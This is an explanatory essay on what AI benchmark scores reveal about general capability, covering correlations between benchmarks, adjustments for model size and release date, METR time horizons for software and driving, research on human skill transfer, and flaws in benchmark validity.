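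In scores collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Models' ranking on one benchmark therefore predicts their ranking on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category.

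This agreement led Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI describes the method in a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write. In the basic version, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the index's formula gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 27 percent and GPT-5 a score of 73 percent. The formula has no term for a model that is good at maths but bad at driving, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

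A single average summarizes a model's benchmark scores well but loses some information. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. The average of those eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 81 percent. The three factors gave a small but clear improvement with the two linear methods, which fitted best, but did worse than the average with two methods based on decision trees. The linear methods also predicted the other eight benchmarks better from three factors than from the average, so the lost information isn't specific to paid work.

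This prediction test was fairly easy because the other three work benchmarks were still available when one was hidden. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test. We would have no similar benchmark to use in predicting driving from this leaderboard.

### Two skills that rise together without helping each other

Imagine a developer with two teams. One team buys research problems to train on, and the other buys recordings of people driving. They have separate budgets and share no data, and we will assume that neither kind of training affects the other skill. Every year the developer puts both teams' work into a new model:

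| Year | Papers | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 8 |
| 2 | 34 | 24 |
| 3 | 48 | 30 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 |
| 5 | 82 | 52 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, although there is no transfer between the two skills. If the developer had closed the papers team after year 3, the driving scores in years 4 and 5 would still have been 36 and 52. The scores rise together only because each team gets another year of work and funding.

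We can check this by removing the trend. The best-fitting straight line for papers starts at 20 and rises by 15 a year, and the scores differ from it by +2, −1, −2, −1 and +2. The line for driving starts at 10 and rises by 10 a year, and the differences are −2, +4, 0, −4 and +2. Multiplying each year's two differences and adding the results gives −4 − 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 0, so the correlation is zero once we take the date into account.

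A model's score on writing papers still helps predict its driving skill as long as its developer keeps funding work on both. The prediction would fail badly for a developer that pays for research problems but has no driving team, and most companies that sell chatbots may be closer to that case.

### Adjusting for release date and size

Release date matters in the real data too, accounting for about half of the variation in the general factor in Zhu's study. A prediction based only on a model's release timing and size captured 46 percent of the variation in scores on the work benchmarks.

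Epoch AI explains that its correlations depend partly on which models are compared. Its scores for one measure run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank the newer model higher, which raises the correlations. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability for benchmarks to rank them differently.

When Zhu removed the straight-line trend in release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variation fell 14.9 points, from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. Zhu had set 15 points in advance as the threshold for a large effect. The uncertainty matters more than the narrow miss, because the data are compatible with a change between a rise of 5.3 points and a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date probably explains part of the general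 factor, but we can't say how much.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model size, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The models had taken 19 short tests of language tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tests was 0.64. Adjusting for the number of weights in each model lowered it to 0.48, so size accounted for some of the correlation, but most of it remained.

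Kearns argues that the general factor is a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation and correlated with the number of weights. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and rescales the scores, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent, so the rescaling, rather than the adjustment for size, broke up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8 percent, so we shouldn't read much into the exact share in any of these studies.

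Adjusting scores for model size and release date can remove too much or too little. If a single ability drove all the scores and grew every year, removing the yearly trend would also remove most of that ability's growth. Yet two models of the same size and date may still come from developers with very different amounts of money and data, which the adjustment doesn't account for. Zhu accepts that strong positive correlations are equally consistent with one underlying ability and with several abilities that improve together.

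### Is the general factor deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together across models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers work to improve all of these abilities because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

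If benchmark scores move together for a deep reason, a company that makes its model better at research also makes it better at driving, whether or not it means to. If the reason is contingent, the model's driving improves only when someone pays for work on driving.

AlphaGo's single skill fits the contingent reading, while the range of tasks that early language models learned from predicting the next word fits the deep one. More recently, developers have spent heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general progress produced those skills anyway. But Epoch AI points out that this spending is also compatible with the training carrying over well to other tasks.

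Epoch AI analysed its own scores with principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second was high for models that do well at tasks such as office work and using a desktop computer, but less well at video, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics.

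The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had focused on building models that write software and carry out long tasks, and those models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

The second component is only a little evidence, because it was barely stronger than one would expect from random data. Many models also had no score on many of the benchmarks. Epoch filled these gaps using the five most similar models, which may have made some patterns look stronger and others weaker.

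Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software persisted in recent models, but that the gap in mathematics may be closing. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index. That could mean that Anthropic began investing in mathematics or that the general ability caught up. "Underperforms" is only relative to Claude's other scores, as the proof about invariant subspaces shows.

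Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that models can't have been trained for and checking whether its scores rise and fall with the general factor, as they should in the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample, because those on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

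Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this check. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. That looks like the deep world, but the pattern test on its own, shown as pictures, had a correlation of only 0.09. With ten models or fewer, a moderate true correlation could easily come out that low. All three tests are also famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

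Training a model on one skill and measuring the others is a more direct test. Those experiments are evidence against both the view that models have only one ability and the view that their abilities are completely separate. Training on office work improved programming, which would not have happened if the abilities were completely separate. But the gains from practice in one text environment spread much less than they would have if there were only one ability. These experiments changed models late in their training, however. The broad pretraining that comes first may raise many skills together, either because the skills share something or because the data cover all of them.

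Driving would be a good unusual benchmark if developers haven't trained their general-purpose models for it. In that case, GPT-6 Astra's lead over the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the cone course is some evidence for the deep reading, but two models are far too few to establish a correlation.

### Why the correlation can vanish among similar models

Some researchers have found hardly any relationship between scores on different benchmarks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores on benchmarks of agent work, such as fixing software or serving an airline's customers. Most of the correlations between the two groups were negative. Six of the models scored between 86 and 88 on a broad test of knowledge, but their scores on fixing software spanned 30 points.

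Restricted range is a large part of the explanation. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but among professional players it is a poor guide to who is best, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, the models in this comparison mostly scored between 80 and 90 on the knowledge test and on a test of school mathematics, while their scores at fixing software ranged from around 20 to over 60.

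We can estimate the effect. Let r be the correlation across a broad group of models, and let u be the spread of scores in a narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the broad one. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the narrower group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation between two skills is 0.79, it falls to 0.31 when the spread in the first skill shrinks to a quarter of its original size. The relationship between the skills has not changed, but the differences in the first skill are now so small that other factors account for most of the variation in the second.

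With a dozen models, chance can easily make a correlation negative, since any value between about -0.58 and 0.58 is compatible with no correlation. Restricted range shrinks a correlation but can't by itself make it negative. The comparison was also mismatched, because the general scores came from base models, which had only been pretrained, while the agent scores came from versions trained further. Some developers had probably put much more of that further training into agent work than others.

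Qin and colleagues then wrote their own test for base models by turning records of agent work into short questions, such as which step should come next. This test was a much better guide to how well the finished models fixed software, which fits the idea that a test predicts best when it resembles the task.

Today's leading models are all good at research, so a small lead on a research benchmark would be weak evidence of which one drives best, even if research and driving scores had risen together for years.

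### Physical control is missing from the tests

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks involves controlling a robot or a vehicle, and Zhu had to leave out the only one that uses images because too few models had a score on it. Kearns used multiple-choice questions in text, and the agents tested by Qin and colleagues worked with software and customers. Among the benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's two components, the tasks closest to driving are operating a desktop computer and playing Factorio, a game about building factories.

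The general factor is therefore like the one in the first three columns of the invented table. These studies can't show whether it extends to driving, because the fourth column is empty. The few attempts to fill it have been small. In one, which retrained nine models to control a robot arm, general benchmark scores predicted success on only one of three tests.

### How fast different skills improve

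If one ability drove performance in every field, we might also expect those fields to progress at the same pace. We can't use Epoch AI's index to check this because, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains, its separate versions for mathematics and software are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, has a measure that allows the comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure from software and research tasks to nine existing benchmarks and separately to driving. For a model with horizon h and a task that takes people time t, the chance of success is roughly

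1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks it averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would then succeed on 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

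METR estimated both the horizon h and β when it had separate results for easy and hard tasks. If it had only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. Many of the human completion times were rough, and some of those for mathematics and programming problems were based on how long one METR researcher took.

The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, and these were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, was doubling only about every 20 months. Doubling every 4 months produces 64-fold growth over two years, compared with 2.3-fold growth when doubling takes 20 months.

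METR calculated the driving figure differently. It started with the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes over, from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners. It gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

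That last step assumes a constant risk of failure. If a system goes k minutes between failures on average, its chance of getting through t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half when t is 0.69 × k. If drivers in the city take over every 20 miles on average, or every 40 minutes, the horizon is about 28 minutes.

A longer programming task is usually harder because later steps depend on earlier ones, while a longer drive is mostly more of the same, with more time for something to go wrong. The two calculations therefore measure different kinds of difficulty, even though both give a result in minutes. Both also use a 50 percent success rate as the standard, which is reasonable for comparing models on code that someone will check but far too low for a car.

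The Tesla data are imperfect because owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, as METR notes, and may take over out of caution when nothing is wrong. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, doesn't publish the figures needed. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017. It is unclear how to interpret that claim, but even 1,000 city miles would convert to a horizon of about 23 hours. By that estimate, the best driving systems had much longer horizons than the best programming models of early 2025, even if they were improving more slowly.

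Tesla's slow rate of improvement is some evidence against the idea that all of AI advances together. It is only weak evidence against the deep reading, which concerns different skills in the same model. Tesla's system is specialised for driving and has its own data and engineers, so it could have improved slowly while a general-purpose model's driving improved fast. METR also collected results on 18 robot-arm tasks, which would have been a useful second case of physical control, but it doesn't discuss a trend for them.

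METR has since been more explicit about the limits of its main figures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with updates up to May 2026, explains that METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do all intellectual work that takes a person two hours. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes it harder to tell how far the strongest models have pulled ahead in software.

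METR also says a task should be one coherent piece of work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A long motorway journey is arguably a short task done many times, so the horizon for driving may measure a system's reliability more than how demanding a task it can manage.

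## Why a test score says less about a machine than about a person

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and much the same is true of AI models. Psychologists noticed this pattern in people more than a century ago and have been testing ever since whether practice at one skill improves others. It rarely does unless the skills are closely related. We can still learn a lot about a person from one good score because we know so much about people in general. We know far less about how machines succeed and fail, so we can conclude less about a machine from the same score.

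### What one skill tells us about a person

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, tested how well 24 schoolchildren could tell apart similar weights, brightnesses and musical pitches. Three people also rated the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a rating were positive, with an average of 0.38. In another group, sharper senses went with better marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, with an average correlation of 0.51. Spearman inferred that these measures had something in common, but added that finding out what it was would be a very different task.

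One possible explanation is that practice in one skill improves the rest. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested that idea in 1901. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess, and then asked them to judge other shapes. With one exception, people improved less on the new shapes than on the kind they had practised. Skill varied even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. One such jump could be luck, but four of the six sets of estimates had too many for chance to explain. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks share identical elements, such as a remembered standard size.

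Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, describe a similar pattern in modern research. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of cognitive ability, and strong players score higher than weak ones. To find out whether chess makes people cleverer, they pooled experiments in which children had chess lessons, and did the same for music lessons and working memory training (practice at holding information in mind). Trained children ended up ahead of untrained children by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

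Most of that benefit disappeared in the better experiments. Children who start a new activity may do better on tests because they expect to, so these experiments gave the comparison group a new activity too. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations when the other children did nothing new, and 0.03 when they did another activity. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, those effects are almost 4 points and less than half a point. The effect of memory training fell from 0.18 to 0.05, although it improved performance on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation. Only one chess study had this kind of comparison group, and its effect was 0.10. Sala and Gobet conclude that clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, and that chess doesn't make people clever.

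Their later review, *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (2020), again describes transfer as limited to the trained skill and, at best, similar ones. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* extends the conclusion to sport, which is closer to driving because it also requires quick reactions to a moving scene.

Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) argues that the debate over far transfer, the carrying over of skills to very different tasks, has made little progress because researchers use "far" for very different distances. It sets out nine dimensions along which two tasks can differ. Three concern what carries over: the kind of skill, how researchers measure the improvement, and how much the learner has to recall unprompted. Six concern the situation: the subject, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, whether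 other people are involved, and the form of the task, such as writing or handling objects. There is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, which a single average for all far transfer would hide. But a first driving lesson differs from writing a paper on most of these dimensions, so even on this view there is little reason to expect skill at writing papers to help with driving.

A researcher who takes driving lessons will very probably learn to drive. By adulthood she has spent decades seeing, judging distances, crossing roads and riding in other people's cars. Writing a scientific paper tests none of this, and it doesn't have to, because nearly every adult has the same experience.

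Suppose that 90 percent of all adults can learn to drive, and that 95 percent of adults who have published a scientific paper can. We would give a researcher a 90 percent chance even without knowing she had published, so her paper raises the estimate by only 5 points. We have no such starting figure for an AI system that writes papers. If we feel confident that it could learn to drive, we are probably applying the 90 percent figure for people to it.

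### From one good answer to a whole ability

The roboticist Rodney Brooks says we confuse performance with competence when we judge a machine's general ability from one task, as we would a person's. Performance is how well a system does one task. Competence is the ability to redirect that expertise to related tasks, according to the summary of his view in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017). In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks observes that we use a person's performance on one task to estimate how well they would do at others. This works because people who perform well at one task are usually competent at related ones.

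Brooks, quoted in New Savanna (2020), gives the example of a Google program that captioned a photo "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". He says anyone who saw a person do this would expect that person to understand a good deal about the world. The person would know something about games, weather and parks, but the program could only write captions.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*, also blames the words we use. "Think" and "intelligence" are what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, because people pack many meanings into them. Someone who calls a paper-writing system intelligent may be crediting it with abilities that nobody has tested.

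The Frisbee example is out of date, because a current vision-language model can caption the photo, explain the rules and suggest what to wear. It has much of the competence the old program lacked. We know this because people have asked such models about games and weather, not because the captions improved.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these inferences. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

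People were more cautious than Brooks's warning might suggest. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change their estimate for the second. When their estimates did change, they did so in fairly regular ways. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model called BERT to predict which pairs would have an effect. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it correctly identified the pair that had about 81 percent of the time. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers affect people's estimates more often than right ones. The average predicted chance of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

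The regular patterns can mislead people about a model that doesn't fit them. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do advanced calculus with several variables but not the simpler kind with one. The second model can do more. But suppose a user correctly trusts the first with arithmetic only, and assumes that a model capable of advanced calculus can also do the simpler kind. If the user has equally many questions of each of the three kinds, the first model correctly answers every question it is given, while the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

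To see whether this happens with real models, they tested eight of them and gave credit for each prediction as follows:

credit = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's confidence that the model will be right, and y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if not. The weight α sets how much doubting a wrong answer counts. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model if it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 percent sure. BERT stood in for the participants. With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when α was 1, at 0.569, and lowest when α was 99, at 0.379.

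Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. The evidence is thin, because with α at 99 the best model scored only 0.392, and a gap that small could well be chance in a test based on 500 sampled pairs. But in one of the more striking cases, Llama-2, a large open model of the time, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second one right.

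These models are now old, and people may have learned to judge newer ones better. The survey also measured reactions to single quiz answers, and people may well draw much broader conclusions from news that a model has proved a famous conjecture.

### Tests that work only if machines err as people do

An exam covers a tiny fraction of what a student should know, but examiners are right to trust it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and well-chosen questions can expose each of them. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

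"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that marks every possible statement or example as valid or invalid. One interpretation is correct, and people hold a limited number of incorrect ones. A keystone set is a smallest possible group of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation, so someone who passes them doesn't need to be asked the rest.

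Suppose the rule at a junction is to give way to cars from the right, and people who get it wrong always give way to the left instead. Testing a learner at one junction is then enough to show whether they know the rule. A machine might follow the rule except when the other car is towing a boat. It would pass the same test, because nobody would think to include a car towing a boat.

A keystone set of questions designed for people is a valid test for a machine if the machine can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues call it Potemkin understanding when a model passes the keystone questions but has the wrong interpretation of the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress a visiting empress.

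"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could apply concepts they could define. It used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model had to define a concept, then recognize examples of it, produce new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

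The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed at producing examples 40 percent of the time and at editing them just as often. Their reported failure rate at recognizing examples was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing gets half of these questions wrong, so the models were wrong about 27 percent of the time.

It is less clear that those failures are unlike human ones. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but giving people the same tasks and counting their errors would be stronger evidence. Some of the correct answers were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Still, the high failure rates show that how well these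 models define a concept is a poor guide to how well they use it.

Test scores are still useful for predicting how a model will do on similar questions. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on another sample from the same source. But we can't infer from this that the model can do everything else a person with that score could do.

Driving examiners also infer general ability from a short test. They watch a learner for half an hour or so, then let the learner drive alone for decades, in snow, past accidents and around escaped cattle. This is reasonable because a person who handles ordinary traffic well will usually recognize unusual hazards too, such as a cow on the road. A computer that drove just as well for the same half hour would deserve much less trust. Waymo's robotaxis have a strong safety record, yet one of them tried to pass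 highway patrol officers on a freeway.

### How a benchmark can exaggerate ability in its own field

A score can also mislead us about the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure, most simply when the questions leak. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, and its training data included the answers to a fifth of the questions on a benchmark. It answers that fifth from memory and solves half of the rest, for a score of 60 percent. On new questions it would score 50 percent. Leaks matter for people too, but a model trained on much of the internet may have seen far more leaked questions than a student with one stolen exam paper.

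Even if no test questions leak into the training data, a developer can train a model for the test by buying thousands of practice problems that resemble those on it. The model does get better at that kind of problem, but it may not improve at other tasks. The models that practised answering questions about robot recordings, for example, got no better at controlling a robot arm.

A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without the ability the question is meant to test. TimeDial, a test of common sense about time that appears in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026), always has the correct answer in the same position. Any program given the options as a list could get full marks by always choosing that position. Similarly, a program can do well on the nuScenes driving test without seeing the road.

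Researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score. A program can check a number or a multiple-choice answer instantly, but people take weeks to review a paper and may disagree about it. Measuring how well a model drives requires a realistic simulator or a car with a safety driver.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common such weaknesses are. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for new language model benchmarks, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that qualified. They focused on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For each benchmark, they distinguished the ability, the task that represents it and the scoring rule. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches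 the correct one.

Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching was used in scoring 81 percent of them and was the only method for 41 percent. Although 78 percent defined the ability they tested, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

Only 16 percent used a statistical test or gave a margin of error when comparing models. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a model that scores 85 may be no better.

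Bean and colleagues also found that around four in ten benchmarks reused questions from earlier ones, which makes it more likely that a model has trained on them. Reused questions can also be a poor sample of the skill being tested. AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on it doesn't show how well a model handles numbers that are harder to calculate with.

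Some flaws make models look worse than they are. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, and a model may have the right answer but get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing skills like formatting separately or letting the model try again.

Their review covers only academic papers up to 2024, and when two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be useful even if nobody has shown that it is valid. A neural network's success on the ImageNet benchmark set off the boom in deep learning in 2012. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and he thinks today's benchmarks are broken but fixable.

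### What commonsense scores predict

The most direct way to judge a benchmark is to check whether its scores predict anything else. Gevers and Daelemans did this for four well-known tests of common sense, including WinoGrande, with questions about what an ambiguous word refers to, and Physical IQA, with questions about how to use everyday objects. They gave all four tests, and revised versions of each, to 23 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They then gave the models eight other tasks that require common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or interpreting an indirect request.

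Scores predicted performance well on two of the eight tasks. In False Beliefs, the system must say what a character in a story believes when the facts are different. In TRIP, it must keep track of what happens to objects in a short story. The correlation between the WinoGrande and False Beliefs rankings was 0.88, which is very strong.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried to predict the results of one family of models from those of the other five. For False Beliefs, predictions based on model size and scores on tests unrelated to common sense were worse than always guessing the average. When they added the commonsense scores, the predictions accounted for up to 48 percent of the variation. For TRIP, the figure rose from 4 percent to 45 percent.

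The scores were much less useful for predicting performance on other tasks. They helped somewhat in predicting how well a model recognizes what a sentence takes for granted, and hardly at all in predicting how well it handles sarcasm. Across all the comparisons, a model's place in a benchmark ranking differed from its place in a task ranking by six positions on average. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference among 23 models would be about 7.7, so anyone who chose a model by its commonsense score would often choose badly.

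The benchmarks' names were also a poor guide to what they predicted. If a test of social common sense measured a distinct social ability, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones, but overall, tests and tasks from the same area were less strongly correlated than those from different areas. Repairing the benchmarks didn't help either. Most of the revised versions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, and a reworded version of WinoGrande had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs.

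The correlations may be weak partly because of the tasks themselves. One had only 31 questions, so a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of almost 18 points either way, enough to hide a real relationship. But these results also fit the view that benchmark scores rise together partly because developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once. Developers have little reason to train a model on a short test of indirect requests, where the correlations were weak.

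The two tasks that the scores predicted well are also the most like the benchmarks, since in both the model must pick the option that fits a described situation. Gevers and Daelemans suggest only tentatively that this similarity explains the result, but the explanation agrees with what Thorndike and Woodworth found in people. A score on a research benchmark should therefore be a reasonable guide to other research tasks but a poor guide to driving.

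### Silly mistakes and broad ability

Clocks and car washes are two well-known examples of uneven ability. In 2025, vision-language models that could answer university-level science questions often misread an ordinary clock with hands. Children learn to tell the time years before they learn any physics, so we can safely assume that a physicist can read a clock. Early in 2026, people shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. Many chatbots recommended walking because it was so close, although the car has to get there too.

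Both examples are now so well known that a correct answer from a current model means little. The model may have worked out that the car has to be there, or it may have trained on one of the many discussions of the question. A better test is a new version, such as asking whether to walk or drive to a garage across the street for new tyres, or showing the model a photo of a clock in a mirror.

Developers often fix failures like these within months, and sometimes the improvement is real and broad. GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.5 at controlling robot arms, for example, can't easily have come from memorizing a few trick questions.

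In other cases, one symptom nearly disappears in a newer model while another remains. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write either an example of a concept or something that wasn't one, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, released less than a year later, did so only 1 or 2 percent of the time. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded their answers. The grade differed from what it should have been about 23 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 33 percent for o3-mini.

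Models can also do more than repeat familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving them examples to copy. The languages had rules that go against common patterns in real ones, so a model that merely continued text in the usual way would tend to break them. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most of the models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, although performance varied a lot and the models were far from the best available. Zimmerman and colleagues present this only as proof that models can act on the meaning of an instruction, and they agree that a plausible answer doesn't reveal how the model produced it.

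Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we should expect such a mixture. They call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. By this definition, a system can be intelligent without finding the same things easy as people do.

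Some people compare a model's odd mistakes to optical illusions. People reliably misjudge the length of certain lines, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Researchers can similarly alter a photo so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it the wrong label. Experiments later showed that such programs were responding consistently to image features that people can't see, though critics had taken the mistakes as evidence that the programs understood nothing.

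We can't conclude from a ridiculous answer about a car wash that a model can't do mathematics, or from a brilliant proof that it can steer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this rule to both sceptics and enthusiasts. Sceptics may need it more, because BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change what people expected of a model on other tasks.

Their case against ranking systems by a single number is weaker. They argue that any such scale is arbitrary and loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly related. But scores on the leading AI benchmarks are strongly related, so averaging them loses less information than they suggest, at least for the mostly text-based work those benchmarks cover.

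Odd mistakes also matter more in a car than in a debate about intelligence. Road safety engineers have spent a century learning how people fail, and they design signs, barriers and driving tests around drivers who are tired, drunk or distracted. A machine never gets tired, but it may fail in ways no engineer has thought to guard against. Testers can find some of these failures by varying scenes in a simulator, but they can expect to find others only after many miles on real roads.
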